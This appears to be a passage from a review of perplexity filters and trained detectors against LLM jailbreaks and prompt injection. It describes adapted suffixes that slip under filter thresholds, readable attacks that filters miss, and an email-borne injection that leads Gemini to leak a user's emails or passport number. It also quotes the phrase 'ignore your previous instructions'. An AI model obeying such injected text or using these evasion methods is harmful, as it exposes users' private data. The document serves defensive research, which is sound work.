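Another 803 records, more than a quarter of the total, are listed as "filtered" by a "token-ratio heuristic", though none scored above the threshold. The audit does not explain what "filtered" means. If the heuristic blocked those prompts, the defence intervened fairly often and the headline figure of zero detections is misleading. If the prompts still reached the model, the label is hard to understand. Blocking might account for the drop on Phi-4, but it could not have made Gemma comply with requests it had refused before.

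### What the audit's detector measured

The audit describes the method of Alon and Kamfonas but ran a different detector, a "token-ratio detector" with a sliding window of 10 tokens and thresholds of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10. It neither defines the ratio nor names the scoring model. The thresholds are most likely multiples of some baseline. They are very unlikely to be perplexities, because most English text scores above 10 and the detector would have flagged nearly everything. They are also very unlikely to be natural logarithms of perplexity, since a threshold of 2 would then correspond to a perplexity of only 7.4.

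On that reading, it is still odd that no window reached twice the baseline. A 10-token window sliding over 100 prompts of 400 tokens each has almost 40,000 positions, and perplexity varies a great deal over such short stretches. By comparison, the windowed filter of Jain and colleagues flagged 8.9% of ordinary instructions.

The auditors write that the detector works against the gibberish suffixes it was built to catch, but they did not make the obvious check of testing it on some. They did not test it on harmless prompts either. Their result could therefore mean either that no perplexity filter can detect the attacks they tried or that this detector does not detect anything.

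The audit goes further and claims that the detection boundary is "inverted", with the attacks scoring at or below the range of harmless prompts. It reports no perplexities for either group. It also defines a semantic jailbreak, its term for a readable attack, partly as one with perplexity in the ordinary range, so without measurements of the prompts the finding is true by definition.

If attacks reliably scored lower than harmless prompts, an operator could flag low perplexity, as detectors of machine-written text do. But if the two groups' scores overlap, no threshold in either direction helps. *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy* suggests overlap, because its human-written jailbreaks scored in the same range as its harmless prompts.

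So the audit is probably right that readable jailbreaks pass perplexity filters, but earlier tests of those filters are better evidence for this than the audit's 3,000 records. The audit is more informative about the six models, four of which refused all 100 prompts without any defence. With the five defences it tested on single prompts, the average attack success rate ranged from 10.7% to 16.0%, compared with 13.3% without a defence. The choice of model affected the success rate far more than any of these defences did.

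That gives limited support to the 2023 design, which left plainly worded requests to the model's own training. When the auditors spread requests over four messages and tested a defence that monitors whole conversations, all six models complied in some conversations, from 5.0% for OLMo to 75.7% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek had refused every single-message attack when undefended.

### The word "purple"

Perplexity filters were supposed to have solved the problem of unreadable suffixes. In 2023, Jain and colleagues hoped this would last, writing that evading such a filter "could prove challenging" even for an attacker who knows everything about it.

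In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Taeyoun Kim, Suhas Kotha and Aditi Raghunathan of Carnegie Mellon University tested this hope, among others, using a deliberately trivial definition of harm. An output is unsafe if it contains the word "purple". This definition is unambiguous, whereas with real harmful requests it can be unclear whether an attack beat the defence or merely exploited a vague definition of harm.

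They trained three chatbots with about 7 billion parameters to avoid the word, and all three avoided it on all 285 test questions. When optimised suffixes were added to the questions, the models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time. A perplexity filter restored the figure to 100%. Its threshold was the highest perplexity of any natural prompt in the test, so it raised no false alarms there.

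The researchers then adapted the attack to the filter. The defence now worked for 0.0% of prompts on one model, 6.7% on another and 24.2% on Llama-2. Nearly all the adapted prompts had lower perplexity than any natural prompt. In this study, unlike in the 2026 audit, the researchers measured and plotted the inversion.

The Carnegie Mellon team concluded that no classifier based on perplexity or length could defend against this attack, but taken literally, that is too strong. A rule with a lower perplexity limit as well as an upper one would have caught the prompts that scored below every natural prompt. It would not have helped for long, though, because an attacker who can push perplexity that low can presumably stop at an ordinary value instead.

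A more serious limit is that the purple experiment tested a filter that scores whole prompts, not one that scores windows of text. Whole-prompt scoring was already the weaker design against adapted attacks in 2023, and the experiment shows that it fails completely against an informed attacker.

### Counting pairs of tokens

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, did test windows, and they went back to an n-gram model to do it. Their main aim was to compare attacks fairly. Papers on jailbreaks report success rates under all sorts of conditions, some counting how many attempts an attack needs, others how long it runs or how readable its output is. A threat model fixes the conditions by stating what the attacker knows and may do. In theirs, an attack counts as a success only if

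- every stretch of eight tokens has a perplexity below a threshold,
- a judge finds that the chatbot complied with the harmful request, and
- the search took fewer than 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations.

The attacker may study the model's parameters while preparing the attack, but must then send it as a single message through the normal chat interface, with the provider's safety instructions in place.

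They give several reasons for using counts instead of a neural network. Perplexities from different chatbots are not comparable, but one table of counts works for all of them. Anyone can look up which pair of tokens raised the score and how rare that pair is. Adversarial inputs can fool neural scoring models, and a table of counts gives an attacker less to exploit. Looking up a count is also very fast and needs no graphics processor.

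The counts come from a trillion tokens of web pages, books, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers, Reddit posts and computer code. The model is a bigram model with add-one smoothing:

P(w₂ | w₁) = (C(w₁, w₂) + 1) / (C(w₁) + V)

V is the vocabulary size, 32,000 for the tokeniser they used. Suppose w₁ occurs a million times. A token that follows it 10,000 times gets a probability of about 1%, or 6.7 bits of surprisal. A token that never follows it gets a probability of 1 in 1,032,000, or about 20 bits.

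Add-one smoothing rates sensible and senseless unseen pairs alike. This weakness matters much less with a trillion tokens, because a pair missing from that much text is very likely to be strange. Longer sequences would bring the problem back, because more of the sequences in ordinary text would be unseen. Boreiko and colleagues found that, for this reason, longer sequences did not separate attacks from ordinary text any better.

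An eight-token window contains seven pairs of adjacent tokens, and its perplexity is the seventh root of the product of 1/P over those pairs. The threshold is 38,276, or an average of 15.2 bits per pair, set so that 99.9% of windows from held-out text pass. If an ordinary pair has 7 bits and an unseen one 20, a window with four unseen pairs averages 14.4 bits and passes, while one with five averages 16.3 and triggers the filter. A stray typing error or an unusual name will therefore not trigger it.

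Longer windows caught more optimised suffixes. With the threshold for each window length set to pass 99.9% of real text, windows of two tokens let through 53.5% of the suffixes, windows of four let through 16.0%, and windows of eight let through none.

The false positive rate is also much lower than in 2023. On a collection of instructions averaging 30 tokens, the filter flagged about 0.1% of prompts. A 400-token prompt has 17 times as many windows as a 30-token one, so if each window had the same independent risk of being flagged, the rate would rise to about 1.7%.

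### What adapted attacks achieved under the threshold

No unadapted suffix in that comparison passed the filter, so an attacker had to adapt the suffix to get through. Boreiko and colleagues adapted each type of attack to the threshold, trying several versions and keeping the best. They print one suffix before and after adaptation, and both versions made Llama-2 start to answer a request about biological weapons.

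| | Not adapted | Adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram perplexity | 26,000,000 | 36,000 |
| Perplexity under Llama-2 | 620,000 | 35,000 |
| Arithmetic operations for the search | 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10¹⁵ |

The adapted suffix falls just below the threshold and is still gibberish, though now made largely of English words. Its perplexity under Llama-2 remains very high, so a filter with a neural scoring model would have caught it easily. But the search adapted the suffix only to the bigram filter, and an attacker facing a neural filter would adapt to that one instead.

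Across all the attacks, success rates against recent safety-trained models were lower than earlier papers had reported, and successful attacks took considerably more computation. Adapted searches still worked, and they worked better than attacks in which a language model writes readable prompts, even though those prompts pass the filter without special effort.

This contradicts the 2023 hope because it concerns windows as well as whole prompts. Boreiko and colleagues point out that the earlier study ran its adaptive tests only on chatbots without safety training, and that its search had low success rates even on those. Jonas Geiping worked on both papers.

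Because every pair has a count, they could also trace where the adapted suffixes came from. Against one version of Llama 3, one type of attack used mostly pairs typical of computer code, and another used pairs found in Reddit posts and old books. The filter has to accept code if programmers are to use the chatbot, so it also accepts code-like text from attackers.

### Raising the cost or stopping the attacker

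How valuable a filter is, given these results, depends on the standard one applies. Jain and colleagues value a filter for the extra computation it requires of an attacker. They call robustness against someone who knows every part of the system "only an aspirational goal" and prefer to test against an attacker who cannot see the detector or the chatbot's parameters.

The Carnegie Mellon team judge a defence only by the best attack anyone can find. They argue that its success against any particular attack is an upper limit on its strength, because attackers can choose another. By this standard, the purple filter on Vicuna scores 6.7%, and its 100% score against ordinary suffixes is irrelevant.

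Whether the extra computation deters attackers depends on its absolute size as well as the ratio. The search for the adapted suffix in the table took 60 times as many operations as the original search. On a processor that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second, the time rises from one second to one minute, which would deter nobody. The search that Jain and colleagues used took 513,000 model evaluations, and 60 times that is about 31 million, which might well deter some attackers. One printed example is not enough to show which case is typical. An attacker may also be able to spread the computation over many requests by reusing a successful suffix, at least until the operator notices and blocks it.

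The 2023 position also relies on secrecy, but Jain and colleagues report in their own review of work on images that attackers have broken detectors whose parameters were secret.

A perplexity filter increases the effort needed for unreadable attacks but not for readable ones, so a sensible attacker may just switch. The best argument for the filter is that readable attacks were found to succeed less often than adapted searches. If that holds generally, pushing attackers towards readable prompts has some benefit. However, the finding compares particular attacks on particular models, and it might not hold for better readable attacks.

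The two standards lead to different conclusions only about suffixes. A filter that lets through prompts copied from public websites fails both, because the attacker didn't need to know the filter existed.

Boreiko and colleagues in effect combine the two positions by adapting every attack to the filter, as the stricter side demands, and limiting the attacker's computation, as the other side does. Their limit of 10¹⁹ operations would take about 28 hours on the processor assumed above. An operator could use results in this form to compare how well a filter protects against an attacker with an hour of computing time and one with a week.

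The Carnegie Mellon team prefers to check the chatbot's answer rather than the prompt. This works perfectly for their toy problem, because a program only has to search the answer for "purple", but real harm has no definition that simple. When the team used a trained classifier from the jailbreak benchmark HarmBench to screen a chatbot's answers to ordinary reading-comprehension questions, the classifier rejected 64.3% of them.

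## Prompt injection, agents and deployed filters, 2024–2026

Readable jailbreaks pass perplexity filters because they look like ordinary prompts. An instruction hidden in an email or a web page is even harder to detect, because most of the surrounding text is ordinary. Such instructions matter most for agents, language models that can use tools, for instance to search a mailbox or make a payment.

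### An instruction in somebody else's text

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* gives the example of a user who asks Gemini to summarise unread emails. Gemini calls a function that fetches the emails, and their text enters the model's context. One email, sent by an attacker, contains an instruction to forward the others. If the model follows it, it calls a second function and sends the user's private emails to the attacker.

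"Forward these emails to this address" is a normal request when the user types it and an attack when it arrives in a stranger's email. Perplexity depends on the words and their context, not on who had the right to give the order. Training the model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help much either, because forwarding an email isn't harmful in itself.

Suppose an email has 300 tokens with an average surprisal of 3.5 nats, and the attacker's instruction adds 25 tokens at 4 nats. The email's perplexity rises from 33.1 to 34.4. Measuring perplexity over short windows helps little, because a window inside the instruction has a perplexity of only about 55. A tracking link in a harmless newsletter, at 7 nats per token, has a perplexity of about 1,100. A windowed filter with a threshold between the two would flag the newsletter and miss the attack.

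The defender's one advantage is that the agent's software tracks which text came from outside. A filter can score a retrieved email by itself, so a long conversation or a page of standing instructions doesn't dilute the result.

### Gemini and the malicious email

Google DeepMind's researchers tested a filter of this kind on early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro. The attacker's email was meant to make the model send out the user's passport number, which appeared earlier in an invented conversation. The researchers generated the malicious text with three automated methods. Beam search produces gibberish, much like the suffix search of 2023, while Actor Critic and TAP produce readable instructions.

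The researchers scored each email by its log-likelihood and set the threshold to flag about 1% of harmless emails. The table shows the success rate of the best text each method found, tried in 500 different prompts.

| Attack | Success on Flash, no defence | Success on Pro, no defence | Caught by perplexity, Flash | Caught by perplexity, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 84% | 99% | 75% | 69% |
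| Actor Critic | 98% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| TAP | 82% | 88% | 0% | 0% |

The filter caught most of the gibberish and none of the readable text. The readable attacks worked about as well as the gibberish, so an attacker would lose almost nothing by switching to them. This weakens the best argument for using perplexity filters against jailbreaks, which was that they push attackers towards readable prompts that succeed less often.

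Scoring windows of 20 tokens raised the detection rate for beam search to 81% with no false positives, and to 90.5% with a 1% false positive rate. The samples look very small, since the table's exact figure for Pro is 68.75%, or 11 out of 16, and the windowed figures match 17 and 19 out of 21. The researchers also chose the window length using the same data for which they report results, and they did not adapt these attacks to the filter.

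The study's test for false positives is also weak. Its harmless emails were 1,000 spam messages without injected instructions, but a working mailbox also has receipts, code and links, which are more likely to set off false alarms.

Asking Gemini whether its input contained a prompt injection worked much better on the readable attacks. Pro caught at least 98.7% of each type, with a false positive rate of 2%. Flash caught 65% to 88%, with no false positives. However, the researchers warn that several defences performed quite differently on Gemini 2.0.

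They also tried a classifier that is not given the email. It checks whether the function the model is about to call is a plausible response to the user's request. If the user asked only for a summary, the classifier can flag a call that sends an email, however natural the attacker's wording was. This was the strongest of the defences they tested on Gemini 2.0, even against adapted attacks. It can fail when the attacker's task resembles the user's, for example when the user has asked the model to forward work emails and the attacker changes only the address.

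### A threshold set on exam questions

Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, compared a perplexity filter with other detectors of jailbreaks and prompt injection. They scored prompts with the smallest GPT-2 model and allowed the filter to flag at most one in 1,000 harmless texts in a validation set. Of the 14,292 harmless texts, 14,042 were multiple-choice exam questions.

The resulting threshold was 291.81. The paper describes the score as an average negative log-likelihood, but a figure that high only makes sense as a perplexity. It corresponds to an average surprisal of 5.68 nats.

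The test used other kinds of text. It included 600 harmless prompts, drawn equally from questions about a passage, general instructions and hotel reviews, and 600 prompts from the same three sources with injected instructions. Another 313 prompts came from a jailbreak benchmark.

| Test prompts | Flagged by the perplexity filter |
|---|---|
| Harmless | 33% |
| With injected instructions | 33% |
| Jailbreaks | 1% |

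The false positive rate was over 300 times the intended limit. The filter flagged harmless and injected prompts equally often, so a flag gave no information about whether a prompt contained an injection. Each of the three sources supplied exactly a third of the prompts, so the filter may have flagged everything from one source and nothing from the other two, which would mean it detected only a kind of writing.

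Two detectors that use a model's internal activations also did badly when the text changed. With the same limit on the validation set, they flagged 77% and 100% of the harmless test prompts. The exam questions evidently differed too much from the test prompts to set a reliable threshold, so the result is evidence against the way the threshold was chosen as well as against perplexity.

SALLIE, the detector that Azov and colleagues propose, did better but still missed many injections. It takes the model's activations after the last token of a prompt, finds the most similar activations among labelled examples, and counts how many of those examples were malicious. It does this at several layers and averages the results. With Phi-3.5 as the model, it flagged 0.5% of the harmless text prompts and missed 32% of the injections. With Gemma 3, it flagged 6% and missed 25%. GPT-4.1 Mini, when asked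 directly, missed only 1% of the injections and flagged almost no harmless text.

The test also included 646 attacks that used images, some with the malicious instruction written in the picture. The perplexity filter caught none of these, because it could only score the accompanying text. An agent that works from screenshots therefore needs some other defence for whatever appears on the screen.

### Off-topic requests to a recipe assistant

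Perplexity looks more useful, at least for some attacks, in *PVDetector* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). They built agents with a narrow job, such as a recipe assistant that must refuse all other subjects. An attack is an off-topic request with extra text meant to override this restriction. The request may be harmless, such as asking for a reason to recycle, and it arrives in the user's own message rather than in a retrieved document.

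The perplexity filter used the average surprisal of the user's message. Wang and colleagues set its threshold using 100 harmless requests, aiming for a false positive rate of at most 1%. They took this procedure, and a handwritten attack that combines several tricks, from Liu and colleagues' 2024 prompt injection benchmark. Liu and colleagues had found that perplexity filters missed a large share of injected instructions, because the text still read well.

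This table compares the handwritten attack with an optimised suffix on two of the models. The off-topic requests were either general instructions or exam questions.

| Attack and request | Success on Llama 3.1 8B, no defence | Missed by the filter, Llama | Success on Qwen2.5 7B, no defence | Missed by the filter, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, instruction | 100% | 65% | 18% | 24% |
| Handwritten, exam question | 99% | 99.7% | 3% | 94% |
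| Suffix, instruction | 54% | 3% | 100% | 0% |
| Suffix, exam question | 52% | 50% | 100% | 27% |

The kind of request mattered about as much as the kind of attack. On Llama, the filter missed 3% of the suffixes attached to instructions but half of those attached to exam questions. Dilution probably explains much of this, because an exam question with four answer options is usually longer than a simple instruction. A windowed filter might have caught more of the suffixes, but Wang and colleagues did not test one.

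How much the misses matter depends on the model. Qwen rarely fell for the handwritten attack but always for the suffix, so the filter caught most of the attacks that worked. Llama nearly always fell for the handwritten attack, and the filter let most of those through. (Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer did not begin with one of a list of refusal phrases, which is a rough measure.)

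The false positive rates for the recipe assistant were 2.9%, 2.5% and 0.3% on the three models tested. The first two were more than double the 1% target, even though the harmless requests covered the same subject and came from the same generator as the 100 used to set the threshold.

PVDetector works on the model's activations. Wang and colleagues fed 30 off-topic and 30 on-topic requests to the model and took the average difference between the two sets of activations at each layer. PVDetector scores a new prompt by how far its activations point in the direction of that difference. On the recipe assistant, it missed at most 0.33% of attacks of any one type, with false positive rates between 0.3% and 2.7%.

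These are excellent results for a narrow agent, but the method detects departures from the agent's permitted subject. Forwarding an email is a normal task for an email assistant, so an injected instruction to do so may not stand out. The direction also depends on the agent. When Wang and colleagues used a direction learned from a travel planner to protect the recipe assistant, the detector missed 27% of the handwritten attacks on Llama.

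### Trained detectors on tool outputs

Most prompt injection detectors that companies release are classifiers trained on labelled attacks and harmless text. They can learn that "ignore your previous instructions" is suspicious even though it is fluent. But they can also learn to rely on the form of their training examples, and then make mistakes when an agent gives them text in a different form.

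*Passing the Test You Trained On* measures this in two simulated environments for agents. AgentDojo covers tasks such as banking and travel, and τ-bench covers customer service. Both include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Running these calls without a language model gives tool outputs that are certain to be harmless. The study then plants an attack in the environment, runs the same calls again, and labels any output that changed as injected.

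The study tested fifteen detectors, and these five show the range. The harmless columns use each detector's default threshold, and the detection columns use a threshold with a 1% false positive rate.

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged, AgentDojo | Harmless outputs flagged, τ-bench | Injections caught, AgentDojo | Injections caught, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
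| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 93.1% | 23.4% | 18.7% |

PIGuard gave its highest score, 1.00, to a tool output that contained only a notice that a password had been updated. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails and 0.5% of web pages, but 30% of AgentDojo's outputs and 67% of τ-bench's, so tests on prose would not have revealed such problems.

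A false alarm also does more harm in an agent than in a chatbot, because one flagged output can stop the whole task. AgentDojo's tasks have about 3.5 outputs each, and ProtectAI v2 would have stopped 69% of the tasks. The 2023 whole-prompt filter flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary prompts. If a filter flagged outputs at that rate and false alarms were independent, it would stop about 20% of such tasks.

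The training data explain much of the difference between detectors. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark of injected instructions in emails, tables and code, but its developers had trained it on complete examples from that benchmark. Its training data also included many attack sentences from another benchmark, as short prompts. When the study placed those sentences in τ-bench's outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of them, and 55.8% of sentences absent from its training data. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on documents and tool outputs with planted instructions, did best on both agent benchmarks. An audit of five of its training sources found none of the attacks used in the tests.

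Format alone can cause false alarms. Removing the field names from AgentDojo's outputs, leaving only the values, cut PIGuard's false positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7% on the set used for this test. The comparison did not include a perplexity filter, but one would surely be sensitive to format too. Repeated field names are easier to predict than transaction numbers, so a threshold set on emails would be a poor choice for database records.

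The jailbreak detectors in *BELLS-O* have a related fault. The median one flagged 50.4% of harmless prompts in jailbreak form, while the median general-purpose language model flagged 14.2%. The benchmark labels a prompt by the request inside it, so a harmless question wrapped in a role-play jailbreak counts as harmless. An operator who wants to block all jailbreak wrappers would consider many of these flags correct.

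Dedicated detectors did best on prompt injection in *BELLS-O*. PIGuard caught 92.1% of attacks with a false positive rate of 0.3%, while no general-purpose model caught more than 69.2%, although those models were instructed to detect harm rather than injection. PIGuard caught only 2.1% of injections in AgentDojo. The two results are compatible because *BELLS-O* used two public collections of prompts and AgentDojo uses tool outputs, but they show that a detection rate is of little use to someone whose agent reads a different kind of text from the one tested.

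### Perplexity rules in NeMo Guardrails

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit for placing checks around language models, offers two perplexity rules that developers can switch on. Both use GPT-2 Large as the scoring model, according to NVIDIA's documentation.

One of them divides the length of the prompt in characters by its perplexity, and flags the prompt if

length / perplexity > 89.79

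This rule therefore flags long prompts with low perplexity, whereas the filters from 2023 flagged high perplexity. It is meant to catch handwritten jailbreaks, which tend to be long and fluent. The threshold is the average of this ratio over a collection of known jailbreaks. NVIDIA reports that the rule catches 31% of the jailbreaks in that collection and flags 7.4% of harmless prompts.

The rule flags a jailbreak of 3,000 characters with a perplexity of 25, which scores 120, but it also flags an ordinary letter with the same length and perplexity. At a perplexity of 20, it flags anything longer than about 1,800 characters, or roughly 300 words. That may be tolerable for a service where people ask short questions, but it would make the rule useless for screening the documents an agent retrieves.

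The other rule computes the perplexity of the beginning and the end of the prompt separately, and flags the prompt if either exceeds 1,845.65. It skips prompts of fewer than 20 words. NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among 50 prompts made with the suffix search of 2023, so the rule necessarily catches 49 of them. NVIDIA reports a false positive rate of 0.04%. The rule is in effect a windowed filter with two windows, so it avoids most of the dilution in a long prompt but would miss gibberish in the middle of an email.

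NVIDIA has since added a trained classifier for jailbreaks to the toolkit.

LLM Guard, another open-source toolkit, has a gibberish scanner that uses a language model trained as a classifier rather than a perplexity filter. The classifier sorts text into clean writing and several degrees of gibberish. The scanner's threshold applies to the classifier's confidence, so it can't be compared with a perplexity threshold. Like other trained detectors, it may do badly on text unlike its training examples.

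### What the checks cost to run

Computing perplexity takes one pass of the scoring model over the text, and the model doesn't have to write anything. Wang and colleagues timed several detectors on the same graphics processor, with Llama 3.1 8B as the protected model:

| Detector | Seconds per prompt | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 0.05 | Small trained classifier |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.05 | Small trained classifier |
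| PVDetector | 0.11 | Activations of the protected model |
| Perplexity | 0.11 | Average surprisal |
| DataSentinel | 1.45 | Specially trained language model |
| Attention Tracker | 1.59 | Attention patterns of the protected model |
| JailGuard | 12.41 | Compares answers to eight altered versions of the prompt |

Checking a prompt with perplexity was fast, but small trained classifiers took half the time. For an agent, the check has to be repeated on every tool output. A task with 3.5 outputs would take about 0.4 seconds to check with perplexity and 43 seconds with JailGuard.

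Perplexity scores take little extra computation when the protected model also does the scoring, although a server that normally keeps only the last prediction has to calculate the earlier ones too. A customer who receives only text from a commercial service has to pay for a separate scoring model.

Cost is rarely an obstacle to using small detectors. *BELLS-O* reports that PIGuard takes 0.21 seconds per prompt and costs about two cents per 1,000 prompts. In the same benchmark, GPT-5.2 took 1.12 seconds to check each chatbot answer for harmful content and cost 95 cents per 1,000 answers.

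Whether a check delays the agent also depends on when it runs. A paraphraser has to rewrite an email before the model can read it. A classifier can run while the model is working, and the software can discard the model's answer if the classifier detects an attack. A perplexity score from the protected model is ready as soon as the model has read the email, before it calls another function.
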